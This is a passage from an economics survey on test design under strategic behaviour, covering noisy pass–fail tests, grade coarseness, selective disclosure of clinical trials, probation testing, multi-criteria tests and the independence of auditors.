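| Standard deviation of the noise | Types that make an effort | Receiver's payoff |
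|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | above 11.0 | 0.43 |
| 3.6 | above 9.8 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | above 8.5 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | above 8.0 | 0.33 |
| close to 0 | above 7.8 | 0.28 |

With almost no noise, more than half of the unqualified applicants make the effort and win approval. Si and Zhou prove that the receiver's payoff always rises with precision at first and falls once precision is high enough. A more precise test makes effort less risky, so more unqualified applicants make it. Greater precision also corrects mistakes due to luck, but few of those remain when the test is already precise, while each unqualified applicant who starts to make an effort goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval.

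A standard of 11 would keep the unqualified out of a noiseless test, but the receiver cannot sustain it. If only qualified applicants made an effort, a result just short of the standard would almost certainly come from a qualified applicant who was unlucky, and she would approve it. The standard therefore falls until enough unqualified applicants make an effort that she gains nothing on average by approving near misses. On a rough test, a near miss may also come from someone who made no effort and was lucky, which gives her a reason to reject it.

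If the evaluator could commit to a standard, she would set it high enough to deter unqualified applicants, and a more precise test would always help her. Committing to a rough test is a weaker remedy, and she has to do it publicly. If she picks the test in private, she will always choose the most precise one, and applicants will expect that. Competition for a single place can replace commitment, because she then takes the applicant with the better result.

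The pitfall depends on the all-or-nothing decision. Si and Zhou also consider a sender whose reward rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate of his quality, with quality and noise both normally distributed. In that case, a more precise signal makes every type exaggerate more, but they all exaggerate by the same amount, so the receiver can subtract the exaggeration and always learns more.

### When coarse grades hurt the receiver

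In these models, the receiver gains from coarse or noisy grades only because they change what senders do. If senders would behave the same way under finer grades, a receiver who interprets grades correctly cannot gain from coarser ones, since she could ignore the extra detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse grades therefore does not apply to a compulsory test, and Si and Zhou's argument for noise does not apply to a test that is already rough.

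*Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals* (Pu, Abel and Carpenter, 2026) measured the effect of coarse grades when senders cannot respond. The researchers gave a maths test to 200 students and recent graduates, then asked 926 Americans to act as hiring managers and set wages for some of them. Managers saw each candidate's gender and letter grade, and earned more the closer the wage came to the candidate's score in the maths part of the SAT, a college admission test. Some managers saw nine grades, from C− to A+, while others saw only three, either B− to B+ or A− to A+.

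With three grades, wages matched ability less closely and managers relied more on their prior beliefs. Among the quarter of managers whose beliefs most favoured men, the gap between men's and women's wages was small and statistically insignificant with nine grades, but reached about 45 SAT points with grades from A− to A+. Managers whose beliefs favoured women showed the opposite gap. Across all managers, coarse grades widened the gender gap only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

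Whitmeyer assumes that the names of the grades don't matter. Managers in the experiment estimated almost identical cut-offs for the two three-grade scales, yet they offered higher wages to candidates with As than to equally ranked candidates with Bs. A design that relies on receivers to discount generous labels may therefore not work as intended.

The candidates had taken the test before any manager saw a grade, so coarse grades could not save them any effort. Outside the laboratory, students may study less when grades reveal less. Pu and colleagues cite a finding by Denning and co-authors that grade inflation lowered test scores for students of all abilities. If studying teaches something useful, employers lose productivity as well as information when students study less.

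## Clinical trials: choosing which results to run and show

A drug company can mislead a regulator without misstating any results. Suppose it runs ten separate trials of a useless drug, each with a 5 per cent chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one is positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the company shows only a positive trial, the regulator sees a sound study that meets the usual standard of evidence.

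Selection also inflates the apparent size of the effect. If each trial is scored in units of its own random error, a useless drug's scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the best of ten averages 1.54. A regulator who knew that there had been ten trials could bring her overall risk of accepting a useless drug back to 5 per cent by accepting the best trial only if a useless drug had at most a 0.51 per cent chance of doing so well in a single trial. She cannot make this correction without knowing the number of trials. A useless drug has a 3 per cent chance of scoring 1.9 or more in one trial, but a 25 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten.

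### When silence has an excuse

Unravelling would force companies to disclose their failures if everyone treated silence as the worst possible news, but this requires the receiver to know that the company has a result to disclose. A company that shows no result may have run no trial, or one that produced no usable data.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who does not know how good their product is. The seller privately chooses a test, sees the result and decides whether to show it. Buyers then pay what they expect the product to be worth. Every test has some chance of producing no verifiable result, so a seller with a bad result can always claim to have none.

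Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test reveals it exactly three-quarters of the time. Let x be the price when the seller shows nothing. Sellers hide any result below x, so the silent ones are the quarter who have no result, with an average quality of ½, and a share ¾x who are hiding one, with an average of x/2. The price must equal the average for the whole silent group:

x = (¼ × ½ + ¾x × x/2) / (¼ + ¾x).

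The solution is x = 1/3. Half of all sellers stay silent, and half of those are hiding bad results. Buyers pay silent sellers the right price on average, but they overpay those who are hiding results and underpay those who have none.

Even a small chance that a test gives no result can protect bad sellers. In an example from DeMarzo and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a noisy test gives no result 2 per cent of the time. Buyers then give a seller who shows no result a 19.4 per cent chance of having a good product. If the test always gave a result, that chance would fall to zero.

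Because buyers are right on average, the seller expects to get ½ from any test, as long as buyers know which one it used. But buyers learn this only if the seller shows a result, and DeMarzo and colleagues prove that it will choose the test for which silence is worth least. Suppose a second test reveals quality 96 per cent of the time, which would make silence worth 1/6. If buyers expected the first test, a seller could secretly use the second, have a result to show more often, and still get 1/3 whenever it stayed silent, raising its average price to 0.547. Buyers therefore expect the second test, and a seller who used the first would average only 0.427. The seller ends up using the more reliable test, even if it costs somewhat more, although it gains nothing on average by doing so.

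The same reasoning favours easy pass–fail tests. The price buyers pay when a seller shows no result depends only on the results that sellers hide, so sellers have no reason to distinguish between the results they show. With the first test, sellers do as well with a pass mark of 1/3 as with exact scores, but buyers' estimates then capture 33 per cent of the variance in quality instead of 56 per cent. Raising the mark to 0.58 would increase this to 46 per cent, because products just above 1/3 are closer in quality to the silent group than to the average pass. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators set minimum standards above the ones sellers would choose.

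### Further tests in secret

Sometimes a sender can hide later results but not earlier ones. For example, a researcher may have to report all data up to some date but can choose the date. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) shows that this freedom can hurt the sender.

In Lou's example, a professor wants a pay rise from a dean, who thinks there is a 1/5 chance that his research is good. She will give him a small rise if her belief reaches 2/5 and a big one if it reaches 4/5. The small rise is worth 1 to him and the big one 1.2. If the dean can see every test he runs, his best choice is a test that good research always passes and bad research passes with probability 3/8. He passes half the time, and a pass raises the dean's belief to exactly 2/5, which gets him the small rise.

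This plan fails if the professor can test in secret. After passing the first test, he would run a second, perfectly accurate one. If he passed that too, he would show both results and get the big rise. If he failed, he would show only the first result and keep the small rise. So the dean would assume that a professor who showed only the first result had failed the second test.

The dean will believe him only if his first test leaves him nothing to gain from a second. Bad research can then pass with probability only 1/16, so a pass is enough to earn him the big rise. He passes 25 per cent of the time (Lou's text gives 40 per cent, which doesn't fit the other numbers), and his expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The dean learns more than she would if she could watch him.

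The loss arises because there are two sizes of pay rise. A manufacturer that faces only a pass-or-fail decision, like the one that designed its own safety test, already has the best possible outcome once its car passes. Further tests could not improve on that, so the manufacturer loses nothing from secrecy.

A company that can hide earlier results is much harder to believe. It can repeat a trial until one succeeds, which takes 20 attempts on average for a useless drug tested at the 5 per cent level. If trials were free, every useless drug would eventually have a positive result, so the regulator could learn nothing from one.

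### The best of a known number

Suppose the regulator knows that a company ran ten trials and is showing her the best result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, find that this result can be more or less informative than that of a single trial chosen at random, depending on the distribution of the random errors.

When trial errors are normally distributed, seeing the best of several results helps a regulator more than seeing a random one. Suppose an effective drug scores 1 point higher on average than a useless one, and the regulator sets her cut-off so that 5 per cent of useless drugs pass. If she sees one random trial, the cut-off is 1.64 and 26 per cent of effective drugs pass. If she sees the best of ten, she raises the cut-off to 2.57 and 45 per cent of effective drugs pass. The top of a normal distribution thins out quickly, so the best of ten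 scores varies less than a single score does, with a standard deviation of 0.59 rather than 1. Seeing all ten results would be much better, because she could average them and approve 94 per cent of effective drugs while still passing only 5 per cent of useless ones.

Selection does harm when errors are exponential, which are never negative and have a long upper tail. An effective drug then never scores below 1, so any lower score proves that a drug is useless. A useless drug has a 63 per cent chance of scoring below 1 in a single random trial, but only a 1 per cent chance if the best of ten trials is reported.

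The Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of an error below x is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), is the boundary between error distributions where selection helps the regulator and those where it harms. The chance that all ten errors are below x is F(x)¹⁰, which is the same curve moved to the right by ln 10, or about 2.3. The regulator can subtract this shift from the score and be as well informed as without selection. In their 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues show that for a single reported result, selection always helps if −log F is log-concave, as with normal errors, and always harms if it is log-convex, as with exponential errors.

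They also find that uncertainty about the number of trials tends to hurt the regulator. But selection can help even a regulator who is unaware of it, if she is strongly inclined to reject. Suppose she requires a score of 3, which would be the right cut-off for one random trial with normal errors. If she is actually seeing the best of ten trials, she approves 1.3 per cent of useless drugs instead of 0.1 per cent, and 20.6 per cent of effective ones instead of 2.3 per cent. By her own standards, the gain outweighs the harm. With a cut-off of 1.64, the same mistake would leave her worse off, because 40 per cent of useless drugs would pass.

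A regulator who could stop companies from choosing which trial results to show might still allow it, because it gives them a reason to run more trials. That argument is weaker in medicine than elsewhere, since the regulator could require companies to report every trial they run.

### What people infer from silence

All these models assume that receivers are as sceptical as the evidence warrants. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player holds private information and decides whether to disclose it to another. They also asked players in both roles what they expected of each other.

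Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent.

Such errors can stop unravelling before it is complete, even when senders have no legitimate reason to stay silent. In the earlier example with grades from 1 to 5, suppose buyers guess that a silent seller has a 2.5. Sellers with 1s and 2s will then stay silent. Their average grade is 1.5, so buyers overrate them by a full grade on average. Doctors seldom find out what an unpublished trial showed, so they are closer to the players who got no feedback.

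### Registration

If companies have to list every trial in a public registry before it starts, anyone can count the trials and see which have no results. The regulator can then demand stronger evidence when a result is the best of ten, and a company can no longer explain its silence by claiming it ran no trial. The registry also has to record what each trial is meant to measure. Otherwise a company could measure ten unrelated outcomes in a single trial and report the one that improved, with the same 40 per cent chance of a false success.

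According to the law firm King & Spalding, a 2007 US law requires sponsors to register certain trials and submit the results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. Results are due one year after a trial ends. The reporting rule effectively came into force for trials with results due after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science that tracks compliance.

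A review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no posted results for 29.6 per cent of the studies that were past their deadline for posting them (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers*, 2026). The review excluded the earliest trials in humans and feasibility studies of devices. On 30 March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials (FDA, 2026). Some recipients may have submitted results but not completed the quality review.

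The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day (Citeline, 2026). A year's delay would cost at most $3.65 million in fines, little compared with the profits from a successful drug. Before any fine, the agency sends warnings and then formal notices of noncompliance. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent notices went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

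Compliance looks better for trials that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. *Study*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes research that found companies had met these requests for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results, on ClinicalTrials.gov or elsewhere. These companies already have an approved product and a continuing relationship with the agency, so their record is weak evidence of compliance in trials of drugs that failed.

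These figures measure how often results appear, not how much registration improves medical decisions. With about three in ten results missing, a gap in the registry is only weak evidence of a failed trial. The sponsor may simply be late, which gives companies a new excuse for not reporting. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that even for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, results took longer on average to appear than the one-year limit.

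### Making useless trials unprofitable

A regulator can also set her standard of evidence so that companies have no reason to test drugs they know to be useless. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator who does not. A trial costs C, approval brings a profit of R, and a useless drug has a chance α of being approved. A company with a useless drug expects to gain αR − C from a trial, so it stays away if

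α ≤ C/R.

In one example, a trial costs $10 million, and 5 per cent of useless drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be useless. To deter the makers of useless drugs from running trials, the regulator has to lower the pass rate for those drugs (α) to 1 per cent.

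The usual 5 per cent level can also be too strict. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a level of 20 per cent is enough to deter companies from testing useless drugs. In the earlier example with normal errors, raising the level from 5 to 20 per cent would increase the share of effective drugs that pass a single trial from 26 to 56 per cent.

Bates and colleagues assume that the regulator has no idea what share of drugs are useless, so she cannot weigh the harm from bad drugs against the benefit from good ones. If nearly all drugs are useless, any rule looser than α ≤ C/R does more harm than good, because companies submit many useless drugs and some pass by luck. Under α ≤ C/R, the makers of useless drugs never apply, so the worst net benefit she can get is zero. Bates and colleagues prove that the rules with the best worst case are exactly those that make useless drugs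 unprofitable.

The result extends to partial approvals, in which the regulator caps the company's profit at an amount that depends on the trial result. The cap must average no more than C for a useless drug. Dividing such a cap by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug does not work. If a company with an effective drug could choose any such cap, it would choose an ordinary test at level C/R, with full profit for a pass and none for a fail.

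Bates and colleagues apply the rule to three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming $50 million in trial costs. The last column follows from dividing that cost by the chance of approval:

| Evidence required | Chance for a useless drug | Expected gain if approval is worth $1bn | If worth $10bn | If worth $100bn | Useless drugs stay out up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | $13m | $80bn |
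| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | $450m | $10bn |
| Either of two trials positive | 4.94% | −$1m | $444m | $4.9bn | $1bn |

The two-trial standard deters useless drugs except in the most profitable markets. The standard in the last row is looser than the FDA usually allows, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. Kaplan found that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval has been one, which would move many drugs from the first row towards the second. Approval on a single trial can still require strong evidence. Bates and colleagues cite a finding that, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases, all drugs approved on one main trial from 2012 to 2016 had p-values below 0.005.

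The rule also deals with companies that repeat trials in secret. Each trial of a useless drug costs C and succeeds with probability α, so a company that keeps trying until it succeeds spends C/α on average. If a trial costs $10 million and α is 5 per cent, that is $200 million. Repeating the trial pays only if R is above C/α, which is the same condition as for running it once. A regulator who sets α no higher than C/R does not need to know how many trials the company ran, provided that each one costs the full amount. Cheap trials weaken the protection, and searching through many outcomes within one trial defeats it, because the extra chances cost almost nothing.

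A more serious difficulty is that companies seldom know that a drug is useless. Suppose they correctly believe that each of their candidates has a 2 per cent chance of working. With a $10 million trial, a $1 billion profit and α at 1 per cent, a candidate's chance of approval is

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.58 per cent,

so the company expects to gain about $16 million by testing it. Only 62 per cent of the approved drugs will work, although the regulator has followed the rule exactly. Lowering α to 0.5 per cent while keeping the same chance of approving effective drugs, which would probably require a larger trial, would raise that share to 77 per cent. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists several extensions of the model, including a Bayesian version and versions in which companies differ from one another or dislike risk.

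## Probation: testing someone repeatedly while they can imitate a good candidate

An employer can watch a new worker for months before deciding whether to keep him, and he knows she is watching. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study how she should test him when a bad worker can behave like a good one at a cost. Unlike the emissions regulator, who committed to a single test in advance, the employer can change the test at any moment and cannot commit to future tests or decisions. The same model fits a regulator who audits a firm over several years.

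The worker knows whether he is good or bad. Permanently hiring a good worker is worth G to the employer, hiring a bad one is worth B, which is negative, and dismissing either is worth 0. The worker gets H if she hires him and F if she dismisses him. He stays on probation until she decides, which costs her k a year.

During probation she looks for two kinds of evidence. A pass can come only from high effort and leads to hiring. A fail can come only from low effort and leads to dismissal. She chooses the rates at which they arrive, λG for passes and λB for fails. A rate of 0.25 a year means an average wait of four years. A good worker always exerts high effort. A bad one can shirk at no cost or imitate a good worker at a cost of c a year.

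### How much testing a bad worker will tolerate

The employer learns only while bad workers shirk. If they imitate, everyone produces the same evidence. Let V be the value to a bad worker of staying on probation. Over a short time dt, imitating gives him a chance λG dt of a pass, which would raise his payoff from V to H. It also spares him a chance λB dt of a fail, which would lower it from V to F. The effort costs him c dt, so he shirks as long as

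λG(H − V) + λB(V − F) ≤ c.

Suppose H = 1, F = −1 and c = 0.5. At V = 0, the two rates can total at most 0.5, in any mixture. At V = 0.5, a test that looks only for passes can run at a rate of up to 1, but one that looks only for fails can run at no more than 1/3, because the worker has more to lose than to gain. At V = −0.5, these limits swap. Only values between −1 and 0 occur in equilibrium, since a bad worker who shirks on probation never gets the job.

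### Looking for one thing at a time

In the example, let G = 1, B = −1 and k = 0.08, and let both sides discount the future at 20 per cent a year. Under the solution to Cetemen and Dilmé's equations, the employer dismisses a worker at once if his chance of being good is below 20 per cent and hires him at once if it is above 57 per cent. Between 20 and 50 per cent she looks only for fails, and between 50 and 57 per cent only for passes. At exactly 50 per cent she looks for both, each at a rate of 0.25.

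Each unit of pass testing uses up H − V of the limit on testing, and each unit of fail testing uses up V − F. The employer's gain from either kind is proportional to its rate, so she devotes the whole limit to whichever kind brings her more per unit of the limit.

At 50 per cent, V is −0.56, and a unit of pass testing uses 3.5 times as much of the budget as a unit of fail testing. A pass is also worth 3.5 times as much to her as a fail, because it saves the 0.08 a year that probation costs and brings forward a hire worth 0.2 a year, whereas a fail saves only the 0.08. Below 50 per cent, the worker is more likely to be bad, so fails turn up more often. V is also lower, so looking for fails uses less of the budget. Above 50 per cent, both effects reverse and favour passes.

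A worker who avoids a fail gradually looks better, and one who goes without a pass gradually looks worse. Either way the employer's belief moves towards 50 per cent and stays there until a pass or a fail arrives. Everyone she puts on probation therefore gets the right decision in the end, but the waits are long and the two types do not share them equally:

| Chance of being good at the start | What she looks for first | Average wait, good worker | Average wait, bad worker |
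|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fails | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | Both | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 55% | Passes | 3.8 years | 4.6 years |

A good worker can do nothing to end his probation early if the evaluator looks only for fails. If she looks only for passes, the bad worker has to wait instead.

Testing also becomes less intense over time. When her belief is 20 per cent, she can look for fails at a rate of 3 a year, because a bad worker expects to lose his job soon anyway. As her belief approaches 50 per cent, keeping the job becomes worth more to him, and the rate falls to 1.1 a year.

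If bad workers could not imitate good ones, the employer would sometimes look for a pass for a while and then dismiss a worker who had not produced one, even though some such workers are good. When bad workers can imitate, she never does this. A bad worker has less to lose as dismissal gets closer, so she can look for fails very intensively without prompting him to imitate, which is better than dismissing a worker just because he has not passed.

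### When to decide at once

Probation is not always worth having. In the example, hiring a worker with a 50 per cent chance of being good is worth 0, the same as dismissing him. Looking for both kinds of evidence at the highest rate allowed, c/2 each, finds a good worker worth 1 at an average rate of c/4 a year. This has to exceed k. In general, the employer should decide at once if

c ≤ k(H − F)(G − B) / (G(−B)),

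which here means c ≤ 4k. With c = 0.5, she gives up probation once it costs her 0.125 a year. She also gives it up if imitation becomes too cheap, since any test strong enough to be useful would then lead bad workers to imitate. She relies on her first impression and accepts that some of her decisions will be wrong.

When k is between 0.1 and 0.125, she uses probation but starts by looking only for fails, because k is too high for waiting for a pass to be worthwhile. For her to start by looking only for passes, k must be low and c fairly low, as at k = 0.05 and c = 0.25.

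### What commitment would change

An employer who could commit to a plan would keep the test constant. Suppose she can look for fails at a rate of up to 20 a year, and the worker has a 30 per cent chance of being good. Her best plan is to look for fails at that maximum rate and for passes at a rate of only 0.15 a year. Most bad workers are gone within weeks, but the survivors wait more than six years on average for a pass, although she is almost certain that they are good. She makes them wait because bad workers would imitate good ones for those few weeks if she hired the survivors as soon as she was sure. This plan is worth 0.058 to her, compared with 0.022 if she could not commit.

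For a worker with a 55 per cent chance of being good, the best plan is to look only for passes and never dismiss anyone. A bad worker who can't be dismissed has less reason to imitate a good one, and passes can arrive at a rate of 0.5 instead of about a third. The employer's payoff rises from 0.130 to 0.150, even though she pays for the probation of people she is nearly sure are bad. If the chance is exactly 50 per cent, commitment gains her nothing in this example. A manager with discretion over who stays would find it hard to keep to either plan.

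Even without a long-term plan, the employer in the model must hire after a pass and dismiss after a fail. Cetemen and Dilmé report that if she could ignore the results, she and the bad worker would both have to randomise for some parameters. They also assume that good workers never fail and shirkers never pass. They show that the employer would not choose to add such errors, but this does not cover tests with unavoidable errors, which probably include most staff assessments.

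### Evidence from workplaces

The field studies that Cetemen and Dilmé cite support the model's assumptions about workers more than its predictions about employers. Monitoring changed behaviour in call centres, public procurement and schools. Among newly hired factory workers, closer monitoring raised performance but could also increase turnover. Ichino and Riphahn (2005) found that Italian bank employees were absent more often once they were protected against dismissal. Jacob (2013) found that teachers on probation were absent less often when it became easier to dismiss them. Dinerstein and Opper (2022) found that giving one performance measure more weight in tenure decisions shifted effort towards it and changed who kept their jobs.

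People evidently respond to tests and to the stakes. But this evidence doesn't show whether employers look for one kind of evidence at a time, whether they scale back testing as the model predicts, or which workers wait longer. The Italian result could mean that bad workers stopped imitating good ones, or that good workers relaxed, which the model assumes they never do. To test the model's main predictions, researchers would need records of what managers were looking for at each stage of probation and how confident they were at the time.

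### Candidates who fail on purpose

A candidate may also want to look worse for a while. In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) study an examiner who assigns a fixed number of tasks and can choose each one based on earlier results. The candidate doesn't mind effort and cares only about passing. He can't exceed his ability on any task, but he can fail any of them on purpose.

In one example, an examiner sets three tasks, following the plan that would be best if everyone tried their hardest. The second task is of the same kind as the first if the candidate succeeds and of a different kind if he fails. A middling candidate whom she would like to pass has a 16 per cent chance of passing if he succeeds on the first task and 28 per cent if he fails it, so he fails deliberately. This helps the examiner because she wants him to pass, but in other examples such behaviour hurts her.

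The problem disappears if one task is more informative than all the others and no bad candidate is better than any good candidate at any task. Deb and Stewart prove that the examiner should then assign the most informative task every time and pass anyone with enough successes. Everyone tries their hardest, and the examiner does not need to commit to the test in advance. The second condition can fail if some good candidates are specialists. The most informative task may then be one where failure suggests a good candidate. If the examiner passed the people who failed it, everyone would fail it on purpose, so she does better with a less informative task.

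An easy task can be useful even if it reveals nothing about ability. Suppose everyone can do the first of three tasks. Some good candidates are certain to succeed on the second and others on the third, while bad candidates have an even chance on each. If candidates need to succeed on only one of the last two tasks, a bad candidate passes 75 per cent of the time. The examiner can instead judge candidates only on the second task if they succeed on the first, and only on the third if they fail the first. Good candidates then complete or deliberately fail the first task so that they are judged on the one they are sure of. They always pass, while bad candidates pass only half the time.

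### Two tests together or one after the other

European banks report their liquidity every month and their leverage every quarter. Liquid assets must at least equal the cash a bank expects to pay out over 30 days, and capital must be at least 3 per cent of total assets. A bank with capital of 2.9, total assets of 100, liquid assets of 30 and expected outflows of 30 passes the liquidity test but fails the leverage test. If it sells 5 of its liquid assets before the end of the quarter and uses the money to repay debt, its leverage ratio rises to 3.05 per cent. It can then buy the assets back before the next liquidity report and pass both tests without meeting both standards at once. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) cites documented cases of this practice. The European Central Bank responded by raising the leverage requirement for six banks.

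*Multi-dimensional Test Design* shows that testing both ratios on the same day is the right remedy if those tested really improve, but not if they only fake improvement. In the model, an evaluator with two criteria wants to accept as many qualified candidates as possible and no unqualified ones. A candidate can change his two attributes, which lowers his utility by the distance he moves them, and acceptance raises it by 1.

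Suppose a biotech company wants a scientist with management experience of at least 1 and scientific experience at least as great as his management experience. Candidates can tailor their profiles, so the company makes each test stricter by a distance of 1. It now requires management experience of at least 2, and scientific experience that exceeds management experience by at least 1.41. Like the emissions regulator's higher pass mark, this keeps unqualified candidates out.

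A candidate with skill levels of 2 in management and 2.3 in science is qualified. If the company checks both at once, he has to claim 3.41 in science, which takes 1.11 units of effort, so he gives up. If it checks management first, he passes honestly and then shifts his profile to 1.44 in management and 2.86 in science. This takes 0.79 units of effort, and he gets the job. Testing in a known order makes faking easier, but the strict tests still keep unqualified candidates out, so only qualified ones benefit. Qiu and Shan point out that repeating the first test at the end would reduce this advantage, because the candidate would have to change his profile back.

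If candidates really change, as when a borrower pays off debt instead of spreading it over more cards, the company can use its true criteria but has to apply them together. Take a candidate with 1 in management and 0.5 in science. If the company tests management first, he passes, then lets some of his management skills lapse as he builds up his science. He ends with 0.75 in each, for an effort of 0.35, and the company has hired someone who lacks the management experience it wanted. If the company tests both at once, he raises his science to 1, for an effort of 0.5, and is qualified when he starts work. Giving the tests in a secret random order works equally well unless the criteria conflict sharply.

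These results depend on the evaluator refusing to accept even one unqualified candidate. If she instead has to accept every qualified candidate and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best procedure for dealing with fakers depends on how candidates' attributes are distributed.

### When to ask for new evidence

Patients waiting for a liver in the United States are ranked mainly by a score calculated from laboratory results, with higher scores for sicker patients. Transplant centres must update the score every week for the sickest patients and every one, three or twelve months for the others, but they may update it sooner. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that Gordon and colleagues studied the official records and found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority, but waited until the deadline to report changes that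 lowered it.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez model this with two periods and an organ to allocate at the end of the second. The centre can run an extra test and hide the result, but it cannot falsify one. At moderate testing costs, an authority that ignored the possibility of hidden results would ask for a test in the second period only if it had received no result in the first.

Suppose 70 per cent of patients are urgent cases at first, and each patient's status stays the same with probability 0.8. A test costs the centre 0.2 of the value of an organ, and without a test the centre learns the patient's status by chance one time in five. The centre's expected payoff is 0.48 if it waits for the requested test, and 0.51 if it tests early and reports only an urgent result. Once an urgent result is reported, the authority asks for nothing more, although one in five of those patients has since improved.

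The remedy is to ask for a second test unless the centre has reported an unfavourable result. A favourable early result then no longer excuses the centre from testing again, so the centre has no reason to seek one. If another test would be too burdensome for the authority, and early testing is burdensome enough to deter the centre, the authority does better to promise the organ on the basis of the first favourable result. The American rule of testing the sickest patients most often is already a partial remedy. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez suggest also shortening the interval before the next test after any report that raises a patient's priority. The delays that Gordon and colleagues found fit the incentive in the model, but they do not show how centres would respond to such a schedule.

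## Paid auditors and raters: when the tester's report can be altered

Companies usually choose and pay the people who audit their accounts, rate their bonds or certify their factories. An auditor may measure correctly and still report a different result, because a client who dislikes the report can hire someone more accommodating next year. Raising the pass mark helped the emissions regulator, but it does little here, since the auditor can write down a better number about as easily as a worse one. The receiver has to judge how likely the auditor is to have reported what they found.

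### How much independence is enough

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* measures a laboratory's independence by a probability, χ. The sender publicly commissions a report, specifying the result the laboratory should give for each finding. With probability χ, the laboratory follows these instructions. Otherwise, the sender learns the true state and writes the result itself. The receiver sees the result but not who wrote it. The model is Bayesian persuasion at χ = 1 and cheap talk at χ = 0.

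The earlier car example, with 30 per cent of cars safe and approval at a belief of 50 per cent, is not in the paper but shows how the model works. A manufacturer that controls the report always writes "pass". Suppose an independent laboratory passes every safe car and a share q of unsafe ones. Altogether, a share χq + 1 − χ of unsafe cars then pass. The regulator trusts a pass only if this share is at most 3/7, so the manufacturer has to commission a report with

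q ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ).

| χ | Unsafe cars that the official report may pass | Cars approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 36.5% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 28.6% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 18.4% | 60% |
| 4/7 | 0% | 60% |
| Below 4/7 | – | 0% |

As the laboratory weakens, the manufacturer keeps its approvals by commissioning a stricter report. If it still used the original report at χ = 0.9, a car that passed would be only 47 per cent likely to be safe, and the regulator would reject it. At χ = 4/7 (about 0.571), the official report is perfectly accurate and can't be made any stricter. At χ = 0.57, a car that passes is only 49.9 per cent likely to be safe, so the regulator rejects it and approvals fall from 60 per cent to zero.

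The regulator cannot soften this drop by approving only some of the cars that pass. A manufacturer that controls the report will write "pass" however small the chance of approval, because it loses nothing by doing so, and a pass stays just as unreliable. The paper proves that such a sudden drop happens for some prior belief and some χ whenever the sender would ever benefit from commitment. A drop at exactly χ = 1 is rare, because it requires a receiver who will take the sender's favourite action only after ruling out some state completely. A regulator who wanted to be 90 per cent sure that a car was safe would need χ to be at least 0.95.

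The model also allows χ to vary with the state. In the car example, only its value for unsafe cars matters, since a safe car passes whoever writes the report. A laboratory that is independent on average may still yield to pressure when a car fails.

All this assumes that the two sides settle on the equilibrium the manufacturer likes best. The assumption matters little under full commitment, because the sender then typically gets the same payoff in every equilibrium (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024, *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*). It matters more when the laboratory is weak. At χ = 0.6 there is also an equilibrium in which the regulator rejects every car. Manufacturers that control the report then lose nothing by writing "fail" for safe cars and "pass" for unsafe ones, and if they do, a pass is only 39 per cent likely to mean a safe car.

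### When a weaker institution helps the receiver

The car regulator gains nothing at any level of χ, because the manufacturer always designs the report to leave her indifferent. A receiver with more than two options can do better when the institution is less credible.

In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 per cent, a small one if it thinks the chance is between 25 and 75 per cent, and none if it thinks the chance is below 25 per cent.

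With a fully independent bank, the leader commissions a report that is right three-quarters of the time. The firm invests heavily after good news and still invests a little after bad news, because bad news leaves a 25 per cent chance that the economy is good. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If χ is only 2/3, the firm would no longer invest heavily after good news from that report, so the leader has to commission a perfectly accurate one. That report sometimes shows that the economy is certainly bad, so the firm avoids investing in some bad economies and its expected profit rises to 1/3.

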